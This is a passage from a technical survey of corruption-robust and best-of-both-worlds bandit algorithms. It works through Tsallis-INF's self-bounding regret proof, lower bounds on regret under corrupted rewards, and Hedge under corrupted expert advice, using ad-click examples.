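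If C is at most T^a, SAPO receives at most about one unit of corruption on average. Lykouris and colleagues argue that it then behaves as it would on random rewards, which gives pseudo-regret of order C, up to logarithms and the usual factors for K and the gaps. If C is larger, SAPO may treat the rewards as adversarial and have regret of order √T in its own layer. The faster layers can repeat its mistakes in about T^a times as many rounds, so the total regret is of order T^(1/2+a).

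The table shows the tradeoff for 100 million visitors, ignoring constants, logarithms, K and the gaps.

| a | Corruption covered, T^a | Pseudo-regret beyond it, T^(1/2+a) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 63,000 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.4 | 1,585 | 15,800,000 |

Setting a = 0 gives SAPO alone and the plain best-of-both-worlds guarantee. Covering twice as much corruption doubles the pseudo-regret allowed once corruption exceeds the limit, so this protection has a large drawback. At a = 0.25, 101 units of corruption raise the pseudo-regret bound from the order of 100 to the order of a million.

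Lykouris and colleagues only sketch the proof, and the sketch has a gap. SAPO's bound for random rewards assumes no corruption, and they note that such analyses fail when the data are even slightly corrupted. The claim is still plausible, because a single detection requires a surplus of about 130/g in observed rewards, and SAPO switches only after on the order of log T detections. The small amount of corruption that reaches its layer is therefore unlikely to trigger the switch.

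## Self-bounding regret and the Tsallis-INF algorithm

Tsallis-INF is plain FTRL with a square-root penalty. It has pseudo-regret of order Σ log T/Δ_i for random rewards and √(KT) for any rewards, without the tests of SAO and SAPO or the gap estimates of EXP3++. Audibert and Bubeck's 2009 algorithm for adversarial rewards was almost the same, and Zimmert and Seldin proved the logarithmic bound nine years later. In *Amazing progress in adversarially robust stochastic multi-armed bandits*, Bubeck calls this a total surprise, because the algorithm involves no reasoning about confidence intervals or how the rewards arise.

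### The algorithm and one update

Let L_i be the total estimated loss of arm i so far. In round t, the learner does the following:

1. It finds the probabilities p_i that minimize Σ p_i L_i − (4/η_t) Σ √p_i, where the learning rate is η_t = 2/√t.
2. It draws an arm using these probabilities and observes that arm's loss.
3. It divides the loss by the arm's probability and adds the result to that arm's L_i. The other totals stay the same.

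The sum Σ √p_i is largest when all probabilities are equal, so subtracting it keeps them spread out. Apart from scaling and constants, it is the Tsallis entropy with power 1/2, from a family of entropies that Constantino Tsallis proposed in 1988. Setting the derivative to zero gives

p_i = 4 / (η_t (L_i − x))² = t / (L_i − x)²

where x is the one number below all the L_i that makes the probabilities add up to 1. There is no closed formula for x, hence the name INF, for "implicitly normalized forecaster". Newton's method finds it in a few steps if it starts from the previous round's value. The learning rate depends only on t, so the learner needs no advance knowledge of T, the gaps or the corruption.

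Suppose three ads have estimated losses of 10, 17 and 24 at round 36. Then x = 3, because 36/7² + 36/14² + 36/21² = 1. The learner draws ad 2 with probability 36/14² ≈ 0.184. If it does and the visitor does not click, the loss of 1 is divided by that probability, which adds 14²/36 ≈ 5.44 to ad 2's estimated loss.

| | Ad 1 | Ad 2 | Ad 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated loss before round 36 | 10 | 17 | 24 |
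| Probability in round 36 (x = 3) | 0.735 | 0.184 | 0.082 |
| Estimated loss after round 36 | 10 | 22.44 | 24 |
| Probability in round 37 (x = 3.256) | 0.814 | 0.100 | 0.086 |

Newton's method goes from 3 to 3.270 and then to 3.256. One missed click nearly halves the probability of ad 2, and most of the lost probability goes to ad 1. If the visitor had clicked, the loss would have been 0 and no estimate would have changed, but the probabilities would still have moved very slightly toward equality because the learning rate falls with t.

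Zimmert and Seldin also analyze a version of the algorithm with less noisy loss estimates. For any arm i whose probability p_i is at least 16/t, the estimate is ½ + (loss − ½)/p_i if the learner played the arm and ½ if it did not. This estimate is still unbiased, but the number divided by p_i is now at most ½ in absolute value instead of 1, so the learning rate can double to 4/√t. The proven adversarial bound changes from 4√(KT) + 1 to 2√(KT) + 10K ln T + 16, and the leading constant in the bound for random rewards falls from 4 to 1.

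### Putting regret on both sides of an inequality

Write i* for the best arm and p_{i,t} for the average probability of playing arm i in round t, over all the randomness in earlier rounds. The proof of both guarantees starts from one inequality:

regret ≤ B Σ_t Σ_{i≠i*} √(p_{i,t} / t)

Here B is a constant. *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (Masoudian and Seldin, 2021) gives B = 5/4 for the less noisy version, plus smaller terms that the rest of this argument omits.

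The inequality comes from the two terms in the regret bound for any FTRL learner. One comes from the penalty, which keeps the learner from putting all its probability on the best arm, i*. In round t this term is of order (Σ √p_i − 1)/√t. Since √p_{i*} is at most 1, the numerator is at most the sum of √p_i over the other arms.

The other cost comes from noise in the loss estimates. Arm i contributes about η_t · p_i^(3/2) times its squared estimate. The squared estimate averages at most 1/p_i, which leaves η_t √p_i. A finer calculation multiplies this by (1 − p_i), because a loss on an arm that the learner nearly always plays hardly changes the probabilities. For the best arm,

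√p_{i*} (1 − p_{i*}) ≤ 1 − p_{i*} = Σ_{i≠i*} p_i ≤ Σ_{i≠i*} √p_i

so its contribution, too, is at most a sum over the other arms. Bubeck presents a shorter proof for a variant whose penalty also contains the terms √(1 − p_i). These make it easier to exclude the best arm, though B rises to 10.

**Any rewards.** The K − 1 probabilities in the inner sum add up to at most 1, so their square roots add up to at most √(K − 1). The sum of 1/√t over T rounds is at most 2√T. Therefore

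regret ≤ 2B √((K − 1)T)

**Random rewards.** Regret now has a second expression, Σ_t Σ_i Δ_i p_{i,t}. For any two numbers, ab ≤ (a² + b²)/2. With a = √(Δ_i p_{i,t}) and b = B/√(Δ_i t), this says

B √(p_{i,t} / t) ≤ ½ Δ_i p_{i,t} + B² / (2Δ_i t)

Sum both sides over all rounds and all arms except i*. The left side becomes the upper bound on regret, and the first term on the right becomes exactly half the regret:

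regret ≤ ½ regret + ½ B² Σ_{i≠i*} (1/Δ_i) Σ_t 1/t

Subtract half the regret from both sides and double what is left. Since Σ_t 1/t is at most ln T + 1,

regret ≤ B² Σ_{i≠i*} (ln T + 1) / Δ_i

The regret bounds itself by limiting how often the learner can play a suboptimal arm. Playing arm i with probability p adds Δ_i p to the expected regret, while the first inequality allows only about B√(p/t). The added regret exceeds this limit once p is greater than B²/(Δ_i² t), so the learner cannot keep playing the arm more often than that. A rate of 1/(Δ_i² t) adds up to about log T/Δ_i² plays, which matches the order of the lower bound.

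The learner's loss estimates are not accurate, and the proof does not require them to be. If an arm with a gap of Δ = 0.1 is played with probability 1/(Δ²t) in round t, its estimated deficit after a million rounds is about 100,000, but the standard deviation of that estimate can be around 70,000. Zimmert and Seldin point out that standard concentration inequalities cannot show that such an estimate is close to its mean. EXP3++ relied on accurate gap estimates, so it had to explore more, which added a logarithmic factor to its regret bound.

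### Corruption adds a square root

The argument for random rewards needs regret to be large whenever the learner plays bad arms often. Zimmert and Seldin turned this into a definition. An environment satisfies a self-bounding constraint if, for some gaps Δ_i and some constant M,

regret ≥ Σ_t Σ_i Δ_i p_{i,t} − M

The condition only has to hold at the final round T. It holds with equality and M = 0 both for random rewards and for a stochastically constrained adversary, so the changing mean rewards that made UCB1 and Thompson sampling fail hardly affect Tsallis-INF. It also follows that two copies of Tsallis-INF can choose the two arms in a dueling bandit with regret of order Σ log T/Δ_i.

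An adversary with corruption budget C satisfies the constraint with M = 2C. To see this, measure regret on the corrupted losses and compare the learner with i*, the arm that was best before corruption. The best arm in hindsight is at least as good as i*, so regret is at least

(learner's corrupted loss) − (corrupted loss of i*)

Replacing the corrupted losses with the true ones changes the learner's total loss and the best arm's total loss by at most C each. The expected difference between the two true totals is Σ_t Σ_i Δ_i p_{i,t}, so regret is at least this sum minus 2C. The adversary must be weak, meaning that it fixes the losses before the learner draws an arm, because otherwise the loss estimates would not be unbiased.

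Now choose any number λ between 0 and 1. By the constraint, λ times (regret − Σ Δ_i p_{i,t} + M) is never negative, so adding it to the regret gives an upper bound:

regret ≤ (1 + λ) · regret − λ Σ_t Σ_i Δ_i p_{i,t} + λM

Replace the regret on the right with its bound B Σ √(p_{i,t}/t). Each arm then contributes (1 + λ)B√(p/t) − λΔ_i p in round t. Whatever p is, this is at most (1 + λ)²B²/(4λΔ_i t), and therefore at most B²/(λΔ_i t). With G = B² Σ_{i≠i*} (ln T + 1)/Δ_i,

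regret ≤ G/λ + λM

If M is at most G, setting λ = 1 gives at most 2G. If M is larger, setting λ = √(G/M) gives 2√(GM). Substituting M = 2C gives corrupted pseudo-regret of order

Σ log T/Δ_i + √(C Σ log T/Δ_i)

The number λ appears only in the proof, so the learner never has to choose it or know C. The next table evaluates these terms, without constants, for a million visitors and ten ads, nine of which are 0.1 worse than the best.

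| C | Σ ln T/Δ_i | √(C Σ ln T/Δ_i) | Sum | √(KT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,243 | 0 | 1,243 | 3,162 |
| 1,000 | 1,243 | 1,115 | 2,358 | 3,162 |
| 100,000 | 1,243 | 11,151 | 12,394 | 3,162 |

Both bounds hold at once, so the guarantee is the smaller of the two. The √(KT) bound becomes the smaller one at C of about 2,960, and corruption beyond that does not raise the guarantee. With the published constants for the less noisy version, the corruption-dependent bound is about 5,430 at C = 0 and 7,390 at C = 1,000, and it exceeds the adversarial bound of 7,720 from around C = 1,200.

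These figures are for corrupted regret. Clean regret can be up to 2C higher, so its guarantee is 4,358 at C = 1,000 and useless at C = 100,000. Because √(CG) is never more than the average of C and G, the clean bound is of order C + Σ log T/Δ_i. This is still better than CBARBAR's C + Σ log²T/Δ_i, which comes to about 18,200 at C = 1,000. Ito argues that no algorithm can improve on the square-root dependence of corrupted regret on C.

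### Why the power is one half

The square root is the α = 1/2 case of a family of penalties that use p_i^α with α between 0 and 1. As α approaches 1, the penalty becomes the entropy of Exp3, and as α approaches 0, it becomes the log-barrier −Σ ln p_i, which Wei and Luo used in their 2018 algorithm BROAD. For adversarial rewards, every fixed α strictly between 0 and 1 gives regret of order √(KT), and 1/2 differs only in having the best constant. The main reason to choose 1/2 comes from random rewards.

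With random rewards, a bad arm's estimated loss exceeds the best arm's by about Δt after t rounds. Putting this into each penalty's formula, with a learning rate of order 1/√t, shows how often the learner would play the arm:

| Penalty | α | Probability of the bad arm | At Δ = 0.1, t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-barrier | 0 | 1/(Δ√t) | 1 in 100 |
| Square root | 1/2 | 1/(Δ²t) | 1 in 10,000 |
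| Entropy | 1 | exp(−Δ√t) | about 1 in 10^43 |

Only the square root gives the right rate. With the log-barrier, the learner plays the bad arm a hundred times too often in this example, and the extra plays add up to regret of order √T. With entropy, the learner almost stops playing the bad arm. If unlucky losses make the best arm look worse than it is, the learner may then take extremely long to find out.

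Penalties with other values of α could work with a different learning rate, but it would have to be proportional to t^(−α) · Δ_i^(1−2α), so the learner would need a separate rate for each arm and would have to know the gaps. At α = 1/2 the exponent of Δ_i is zero, so the rate doesn't depend on the gaps. Wei and Luo's algorithm, BROAD, has to tune its learning rate by restarting with new guesses. Zimmert and Seldin calculate that BROAD's bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of up to K for random rewards and √log T for adversarial ones.

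For a general α, the penalty term in the proof grows like p_i^α and the noise term like p_i^(1−α). When α = 1/2, both grow like √p_i, so a single learning rate balances them however often the learner plays arm i.

Jin, Liu and Luo (2023), in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees for Multi-Armed Bandits*, found a way to use other powers without knowing the gaps. They give each arm its own learning rate, the inverse of

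θ √(1 + Σ p_i^(1−2α))

where the sum runs over past rounds and θ is a scaling constant. (Probabilities below 1/T count as 1/T.) At α = 1/2 every term of the sum is 1, and the rate is proportional to 1/√t as in Tsallis-INF. For the log-barrier, the sum is roughly the number of times the learner has played the arm. For a bad arm that is about log T/Δ_i², and with θ = 1/√log T the learning rate comes out close to Δ_i, as the log-barrier requires. So the arm's own history supplies the missing gap.

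With these rates, Jin and colleagues prove regret of order log T for the log-barrier and for any fixed power between 0 and 1, and log²T for entropy. The adversarial bounds all have an extra logarithmic factor except at power 1/2, so there is no reason to prefer another power in ordinary bandits. There is in some variants. For example, if the learner may observe a different arm from the one it plays, power 2/3 gives regret that does not grow with T under random losses.

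### A tighter analysis of the same algorithm

Zimmert and Seldin's proof treats each arm's probability separately and ignores the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1. This makes the bound loosest in early rounds, where the probabilities it allows, B²/(Δ_i² t), can add up to far more than 1. Masoudian and Seldin keep the constraint and use the √(KT) argument for the early rounds, so the logarithmic term starts to accumulate only afterwards. With ten ads and gaps of 0.1, the early part lasts about 1,400 rounds. They also optimize λ together with the probabilities instead of afterwards.

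With S = Σ_{i≠i*} 1/Δ_i, the corrupted regret becomes of order

S · log((K − 1)T/S²) + √(C · S · log((K − 1)T/(C · S)))

where any logarithm below 1 counts as 1. In the ten-ad example S is 90. The first term falls from 1,243 to 631, and at C = 1,000 the second falls from 1,115 to 644. At C = 100,000 the second term is 3,000, which is exactly √((K − 1)T). The adversarial bound is thus the natural end point of the corruption bound, where the earlier proof derived the two separately. Ignoring constants, √(KT) now takes over at C of about 71,000 instead of 2,960.

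With the published constants, this gain is small at a million visitors. Both versions of the bound contain the term 28K ln T, which is about 3,870 here, and the total at C = 0 drops only from about 5,430 to 5,070. The improvement becomes noticeable with long horizons and heavy corruption. Masoudian and Seldin also prove the result for any algorithm that satisfies the inequality with B, so it applies to later algorithms built on the same argument.

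### Several best arms

The self-bounding proof assumed a single best arm. If two ads share the highest click probability, playing either adds no regret, so the term Δ_i p that was meant to offset B√(p/t) is zero for both. The proof can exclude only one arm from the sum. If the learner splits its plays evenly between the two, the other best ad contributes B√(1/(2t)) in every round, and these terms add up to about 1.4B√T.

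This large number is an artifact of the proof, since choosing between two equally good ads causes no regret. Zimmert and Seldin suspected this after an experiment with one bad arm (mean loss 9/16) and a growing number of identical best arms (mean loss 7/16). Over 1,000 runs per setting, adding best arms lowered the regret. Elimination algorithms such as BARBAR do not need the assumption of a unique best arm.

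Ito (2021), in *Parameter-Free Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms with Hybrid Data-Dependent Regret Bounds*, removed it for Tsallis-INF without changing the algorithm. As Jin and colleagues state the result, the regret is of order

Σ_{Δ_i>0} log T/Δ_i + √(C Σ_{Δ_i>0} log T/Δ_i) + D + K

The new quantity D is an upper bound on how far apart the adversary drives the arms that were tied for best. D is 0 for random rewards, so the logarithmic bound still holds. Under corruption, D can be as large as C, so with tied best arms this bound on corrupted regret may grow in proportion to C. The square root applies only to the other term.

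Ito left the log-barrier as an open problem. Jin and colleagues solved it and covered entropy and the other powers as well. They bound the regret from good arms and bad arms separately and mix a little log-barrier into every penalty, so that no probability changes too abruptly between rounds. They conjecture that this addition is unnecessary. Their bounds replace Σ 1/Δ_i with

(number of best arms)/Δ_min + Σ_{Δ_i>0} 1/Δ_i

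where Δ_min is the smallest positive gap. If five of ten ads are tied for best and the other five are worse by 0.1, this is 100 instead of 50. The same quantity D also appears in their bounds.

### Performance on random rewards

Zimmert and Seldin compared both versions of Tsallis-INF with five other algorithms on random rewards. The best arm had a mean of (1 + Δ)/2 and every other arm (1 − Δ)/2. They used the same numbers of runs and rounds as in their test with moving means.

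Thompson sampling had the lowest regret, and the less noisy version of Tsallis-INF came close to it. The basic version was third. UCB1, Exp3 and EXP3++ came next, and BROAD did so badly that Zimmert and Seldin rule it out for practical use. On clean data in these tests, a site that replaced UCB1 with Tsallis-INF would have lowered its regret, in addition to gaining protection against adversaries. Replacing Thompson sampling would have raised the site's regret slightly.

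All the means in this experiment were near 1/2, which favors Tsallis-INF. At such means, the leading term of its regret bound for random rewards is within a factor of 2 of the Lai–Robbins minimum. Real ads get clicks far less often. At a click probability of 2%, rewards vary much less from visitor to visitor, so small gaps are easier to detect and the minimum regret is about 13 times lower. The leading term of the Tsallis-INF bound doesn't change, so it is about 25 times the minimum. KL-UCB, a version of UCB that adapts to low click rates, performed about as well as Thompson sampling near 1/2 and would have a clear theoretical advantage over Tsallis-INF at 2%.

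*Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds* (Ito, Tsuchiya and Honda, 2022) addresses this weakness with an algorithm whose regret bound is smaller when rewards vary little. The bound's leading constant is about twice that of the corresponding lower bound. The algorithm also has guarantees for adversarial and corrupted rewards.

### Random bonuses instead of optimization

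FTRL learners solve an optimization problem in every round. Tsallis-INF does this by finding the single number x, which takes little computation. Many later algorithms combine several penalties and may need a full convex optimization over all K probabilities.

Follow-the-perturbed-leader avoids this by drawing a random bonus r_i for each arm and playing the arm with the smallest L_i − r_i/η_t. The distribution of the bonuses replaces the penalty. *Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Decoupled Bandits* (2025) explains that every such rule is equivalent to FTRL with some penalty, which one can derive from the expected value of the largest perturbed score.

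The bonuses need a heavy tail to match the square root. Suppose a bonus exceeds z with probability 1/(1 + z)², a Pareto distribution with shape 2. A bad arm whose estimated loss is higher by Δt needs a bonus of roughly η_tΔt to be chosen. With η_t = 1/√t, the probability of this is about 1/(Δ²t), the same rate as in Tsallis-INF. With exponentially distributed bonuses, the algorithm would behave like Exp3 and almost never pick the arm.

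Importance weighting requires the probability of the arm the learner played, which this rule never computes. The standard remedy is geometric resampling. After playing an arm, the learner keeps drawing fresh sets of bonuses until the same arm wins again. If the arm wins with probability p, this takes 1/p attempts on average, which is the factor that importance weighting needs. Rare arms take many attempts, but the learner seldom plays them, so it makes K attempts per round on average, each with K draws.

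A newer conditional version skips draws in which the arm could not win, which reduces the average computation per round to order K log K. Lee, Honda and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Learning Rates with Surrogate Probability for Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader*, report that this version ran faster in earlier tests than even the Tsallis-INF update, which itself takes little computation.

The first best-of-both-worlds guarantee for follow-the-perturbed-leader dates from 2023, and until recently the proofs covered only bonuses with shape 2. Lee and colleagues extended them to every Pareto shape above 1. Ideally, their learning rate would depend on the playing probabilities, as in the work of Jin and colleagues. Lee and colleagues instead replace each probability with an upper estimate that the learner can calculate from the totals it already has. This estimate is the smaller of 1/(1 + η(L_i −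 L_min))^shape and 1/rank, where L_min is the lowest estimated loss and the arms are ranked from lowest to highest estimated loss.

For a fixed shape, the adversarial bound is again of order √(KT). The bound for random rewards with corruption has the same form as that for Tsallis-INF, but with K/Δ_min in place of Σ 1/Δ_i. The two quantities are close when all gaps are similar, but if one of ten ads trails the best by 0.01 and the other eight by 0.1, Σ 1/Δ_i is 180 and K/Δ_min is 1,000. Lee and colleagues attribute the larger term to their upper estimates, which can add up to more than 1. They also assume a unique best arm.

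### Small losses

The √(KT) bound is the same whether the best arm loses almost every round or almost none. A first-order bound replaces T with L*, the total expected loss of the best arm. Suppose a site chooses among ten servers and the best one fails on 1% of a million requests. Then L* is 10,000, and √(KL*) is 316, while √(KT) is 3,162. The benefit depends on how loss is defined. If an ad loses 1 whenever a visitor doesn't click, and the best ad has a click probability of 2%, its expected loss is 0.98 per visitor. L* is then almost T, so the first-order bound is barely smaller.

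Several algorithms have regret within logarithmic factors of the known lower bound √(KL*). BROAD and the second algorithm in Ito's paper also have logarithmic regret on random losses, and Ito's algorithm adapts to losses that change little over time. *Achieving Minimax-Optimal First-Order and Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret* (Zhang, October 2026) removed the remaining logarithmic factor from the √(KL*) bound. Its algorithm has regret of order √(KL*) + K for any losses and Σ log T/Δ_i for random losses with a unique best arm, without knowing L* or T.

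Tsallis-INF itself cannot adapt to L* under the standard analysis because of rarely played arms. Suppose that in some round only arm i, played with probability p_i, has a loss of 1. The learner's expected loss is p_i, but the regret bound's term for estimation noise grows like √p_i. If p_i is one in a million, that term is a thousand times the expected loss, ignoring the learning rate.

Zhang's remedy is to play such arms less. In each round the algorithm computes Tsallis-INF probabilities x_i, using the learning rate η = 1/√(K + observed loss so far), and then converts them into the probabilities it actually uses:

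q_i = max(0, x_i/Z − 4η√x_i)

The number Z lies between 0 and 1 and makes the q_i add up to 1. After playing arm i, the learner divides the loss by q_i + 2η√x_i instead of q_i. This makes the estimate slightly too low on average but keeps it from becoming very large. With ten arms and an observed loss of 10,000, η is about 0.01, and the learner does not play any arm with x_i below 0.001. As losses accumulate, η falls and the threshold falls with it, so the learner can play an excluded arm again. Each round, the learner solves two equations with one unknown each, which bisection does quickly.

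The proof for random losses again bounds the regret by an expression that includes half the regret itself. It yields a constant of more than 2,000 in front of Σ log T/Δ_i, so in the ten-ad example the bound is vacuous at a million visitors. Zhang's logarithmic bound also covers only uncorrupted random losses, so Tsallis-INF still has the more useful guarantee for a site that expects some fake clicks.

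## How much regret corruption must cause

The bound on Tsallis-INF's corrupted regret grows like √C, while several papers prove that regret of order C is unavoidable. These results are consistent because they use different definitions of regret.

| Measure | Unavoidable growth with C | Which learners |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pseudo-regret | C | all |
| Corrupted regret in a single run | C, with a probability that doesn't shrink as T grows | those with regret of order log T on random rewards |
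| Corrupted pseudo-regret | √C | all |

### Clean regret grows like C

The first row has a short proof, which Lykouris and colleagues give as an example. A coin toss decides which of two ads always gets a click, and the other never does, so the gap is 1. In each of the first C rounds, the adversary removes the good ad's click. This changes one reward by 1 per round, which uses exactly the budget of C. Both ads show only zeros in these rounds, so the learner's choices can't depend on the coin toss. On average half of those choices are wrong, and each wrong one loses a click that the good ad would have received without corruption. The clean regret averages at least C/2 over the two outcomes of the toss, so it is at least C/2 for one of them.

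The same example also gives a lower bound on regret in a single run. Whatever sequence of ads the learner shows in the first C rounds, at least half of its choices are wrong under one of the two outcomes. So for one of the outcomes, the clean regret is at least C/2 with probability at least 1/2.

Knowing C, seeing both ads' results in every round, or having a smaller gap between the ads doesn't help the learner here. If the gap is Δ, the adversary needs only about Δ units of corruption per round to make the ads look alike, so it can do so for about C/Δ rounds. Each wrong choice adds Δ to the regret, and the total is again C/2 if the game lasts that long.

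However, the first C rounds add no regret when it is measured on the corrupted rewards, because both ads give zero. A lower bound on corrupted regret needs a different attack.

### Bad runs for learners that explore little

Lykouris and colleagues prove the second row for any algorithm whose pseudo-regret on two random arms is at most of order log T/Δ. For any two powers of T, such as T^0.5 and T^0.6, there is some C between them and an instance with corruption at most C on which the learner's corrupted regret is of order C with at least some constant probability. This holds even if the learner knows that the corruption is either 0 or C.

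The proof adapts an argument by Auer and Chiang and looks for a long stretch in which the learner hardly tries one of the arms:

1. Suppose first that nobody interferes, and that ads A and B have click probabilities ½ − Δ and ½. With logarithmic regret, the learner can show A only about log T/Δ² times in the whole game.
2. Divide the rounds between the two powers of T into stretches, each ending three times as late as it began. There are on the order of log T stretches. In at least one of them, the learner therefore shows A only about 1/Δ² times on average, however large T is. Let C be the round in which this stretch begins, so it ends at round 3C.
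3. Now suppose that A's true click probability is ½ + Δ, which makes A the better ad. For the first C rounds, the adversary makes A look as it did in step 1. This takes at most 1 unit of corruption per round, and so at most C in total.
4. Until round C, the learner has exactly the same experience as in step 1. Afterwards only A's results are different, and the learner shows A very rarely. With constant probability, the few results it sees are ones that A could have produced in step 1, and it goes on showing B until round 3C.

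With Δ = 0.1 and C = 10,000, the learner gets about 1,000 more clicks during the attack than it would by always choosing A, because the corrupted rewards favor B. Over the next 20,000 rounds, it gets about 2,000 fewer. After that it can do better than A only by luck, so its corrupted regret is at least about 1,000. The stretches triple so that each one's loss can outweigh any lead from earlier rounds.

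The constant probability may be small. At a gap of 0.1, a learner that explores at the Lai–Robbins minimum shows A about 55 times per stretch. There is roughly a 1% chance that 55 results from an ad with click probability 0.6 look like typical results from one with 0.4. The proof's estimate is much smaller, but it doesn't depend on T.

*Cooperative Stochastic Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) extends the bound to V learners who face the same arms. The extended bound subtracts a term of order √(VT log(VT)) from C, so it is informative only when C exceeds that term.

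More exploration makes bad runs rarer. If regret on random rewards is of order log^β T, the learner can show A about log^(β−1) T times per stretch. Its chance of missing the change is then about exp(−log^(β−1) T), ignoring constants in the exponent. For β below 2, this chance shrinks more slowly than any power of 1/T. Lykouris and colleagues show that average regret, counting runs with negative regret as zero, is then still almost as large as a power of T. At β = 2, the chance becomes a power of 1/T, which can be small enough to ignore.

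Auer and Chiang originally used this argument against adversaries without a budget. Take any learner whose pseudo-regret on random rewards with a gap of 1/8 is at most of order log^β T, with β below 2. For any α below 1, any ε above 0 and large enough T, an adversary that fixes all rewards in advance can cause regret of at least

T^α/8 − 4√(T log T)

with probability at least 1/(16T^ε) − 2/T². With α = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, for example, the regret is of order T^0.9 with a probability that falls only like T^(−0.01). An optimal high-probability guarantee doesn't allow this, because it must limit regret to about √(T log(1/δ)) except with probability δ.

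Therefore, no learner can have both optimal pseudo-regret on random rewards and optimal high-probability regret against adversaries. SAO does not contradict the theorem because its regret on random rewards is of order log²T. An operator who runs an experiment only once may reasonably accept the extra factor of log T in return for SAO's high-probability guarantee.

### How pseudo-regret avoids this

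In the example with 10,000 corrupted rounds, a learner that soon detects A's improvement keeps most of its lead of 1,000 clicks and finishes ahead of both ads, so its regret is negative. If it misses the change in 1% of runs and detects it quickly in the others, its average regret is well below zero. Negative regret in some runs can offset large regret in others when pseudo-regret is computed, so bad runs alone don't imply that pseudo-regret is of order C.

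If the adversary fixes all the rewards in advance, expected regret equals pseudo-regret, so it allows the same offsetting. Auer and Chiang prevent this offsetting with an adaptive adversary, which reacts to the learner's past choices. As before, A becomes the better ad at the start of the stretch in which the learner hardly tries it. But once the learner has shown A more than a set number of times in that stretch, the adversary makes A bad again for the rest of the game.

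A learner that notices the change now gains almost nothing, and one that misses it still has large regret, as before. The expected regret is at least T^(α−ε)/128 − 3√(T log T), so a learner with optimal pseudo-regret on random rewards also cannot have optimal expected regret against adaptive adversaries.

Pseudo-regret can stay small even here, because it compares the learner with the same ad in every run. B never does much better than the learner. A does much better in the rare runs where the learner misses the change, but much worse in the others, where A is bad for nearly the whole game. Expected regret instead compares the learner with A in the runs where it misses the change and with B in the others. Zimmert and Seldin say this difference is why Tsallis-INF can be optimal in both worlds without contradicting the theorem.

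### Experts: Hedge under corruption

Exactly how corrupted pseudo-regret depends on C is easiest to see in a simpler problem, prediction with expert advice. The learner again spreads its probability over K actions, but after each round it sees every action's loss. For example, a weather website that relies on one of ten forecasters each day can afterwards check all ten forecasts.

When the learner sees every action's loss, it doesn't need to explore, so its regret on random losses doesn't have to grow with T. The best action stands out after about log K/Δ² rounds, and each round before then adds about Δ to the regret, for a total of order log K/Δ. With ten actions and a gap of 0.1, log K/Δ is 23, compared with 1,243 for the bandit rate over a million rounds. For adversarial losses, the optimal rate is √(T log K).

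The standard algorithm is Hedge, also known as multiplicative weights. It uses Exp3's formula with real losses in place of estimates, so the probability of action i is proportional to exp(−η_t L_i). The learning rate η_t is of order √(log K/t), so running Hedge doesn't require knowing T, Δ or C.

After t rounds, Hedge gives an action that trails the best one by Δ per round about exp(−Δ√(t log K)) times the best action's weight. With ten actions and gaps of 0.1, the total probability of playing any of the nine bad ones is about 2 in a million by round 10,000. Playing them this rarely would be risky in a bandit problem, but Hedge observes every action's loss whichever one it plays, so it can correct itself.

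Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, prove that Hedge has clean pseudo-regret of order

log K/Δ + C

The proof is short when the learner knows Δ and uses a fixed learning rate η. Write R for the expected clean regret and i* for the best action. The standard analysis of Hedge bounds the corrupted regret by

ln K/η + η Σ_t Σ_i p_i d_i²

where d_i is the difference between the corrupted losses of action i and i*. No d_i² is larger than 1, and for i* itself it is 0. The double sum is therefore at most the average number of rounds in which the learner picks a wrong action. Each such round costs at least Δ in clean regret, so this number is at most R/Δ. Clean regret exceeds corrupted regret by at most 2C, and putting everything together gives

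R ≤ ln K/η + ηR/Δ + 2C

With η = Δ/2, the middle term is half of R. Subtracting it from both sides and doubling gives R ≤ 4 ln K/Δ + 4C.

When the learner doesn't know Δ, the decreasing learning rate adds another term to the analysis. Amir and colleagues show that this term, too, is at most a fraction of R plus order log K/Δ. Their final bound, R ≤ 1,744 ln K/Δ + 32C, has very large constants, but its rate can't be improved. Mourtada and Gaïffas proved in 2019 that regret of order log K/Δ is necessary even without corruption, and the example of the two identical-looking ads shows that C/2 is necessary as well.

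**Old losses must not count for more.** With a fixed learning rate, Hedge is an instance of both FTRL, which computes the probabilities from the total losses, and online mirror descent, which updates the previous probabilities. With a decreasing rate, the two methods differ. Mirror descent multiplies each loss by the learning rate of the round in which it occurred, so early losses permanently count for more than later ones.

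Amir and colleagues found that the choice between Hedge and mirror descent makes little difference on clean data but a large one under corruption. Suppose there are two actions with a gap Δ of 0.1, and in each of the first 1,000 rounds the adversary gives the best action a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0. The best action's total loss is then 1,000 higher. It catches up by 0.1 per round, so Hedge returns to it around round 11,000, with a clean regret of about 1,100. Mirror descent gives later losses smaller weights, so it returns only around round 121,000, with a clean regret of about 12,100. In general, mirror descent's regret under corruption C is of order C/Δ instead of C, unless the learner has some advance knowledge of C and Δ. In simulations with two actions, mirror descent had lower regret than Hedge without corruption and much higher regret with it.

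**Follow-the-leader matches Hedge's bound on clean regret.** It picks the action with the lowest total loss so far, without a penalty or random numbers. Corruption can shift the difference between two totals by at most 2C, and genuine losses make up for that in about 2C/Δ rounds. Its clean regret is therefore also of order log K/Δ + C, so the bound by Amir and colleagues is no reason to prefer Hedge.

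Follow-the-leader can have higher corrupted regret than Hedge. Its choices are predictable, so an adversary can always give the loss to the action the algorithm is about to pick. With two actions, C rounds of this cause a corrupted regret of about C/2, or 5,000 at C = 10,000. Hedge's corrupted regret is at most √(2T ln K) whatever the adversary does, which is about 1,177 for two actions and a million rounds.

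### Shrinking the gap instead of hiding it

Ito proves that Hedge has corrupted pseudo-regret of order

log K/Δ + √(C log K/Δ)

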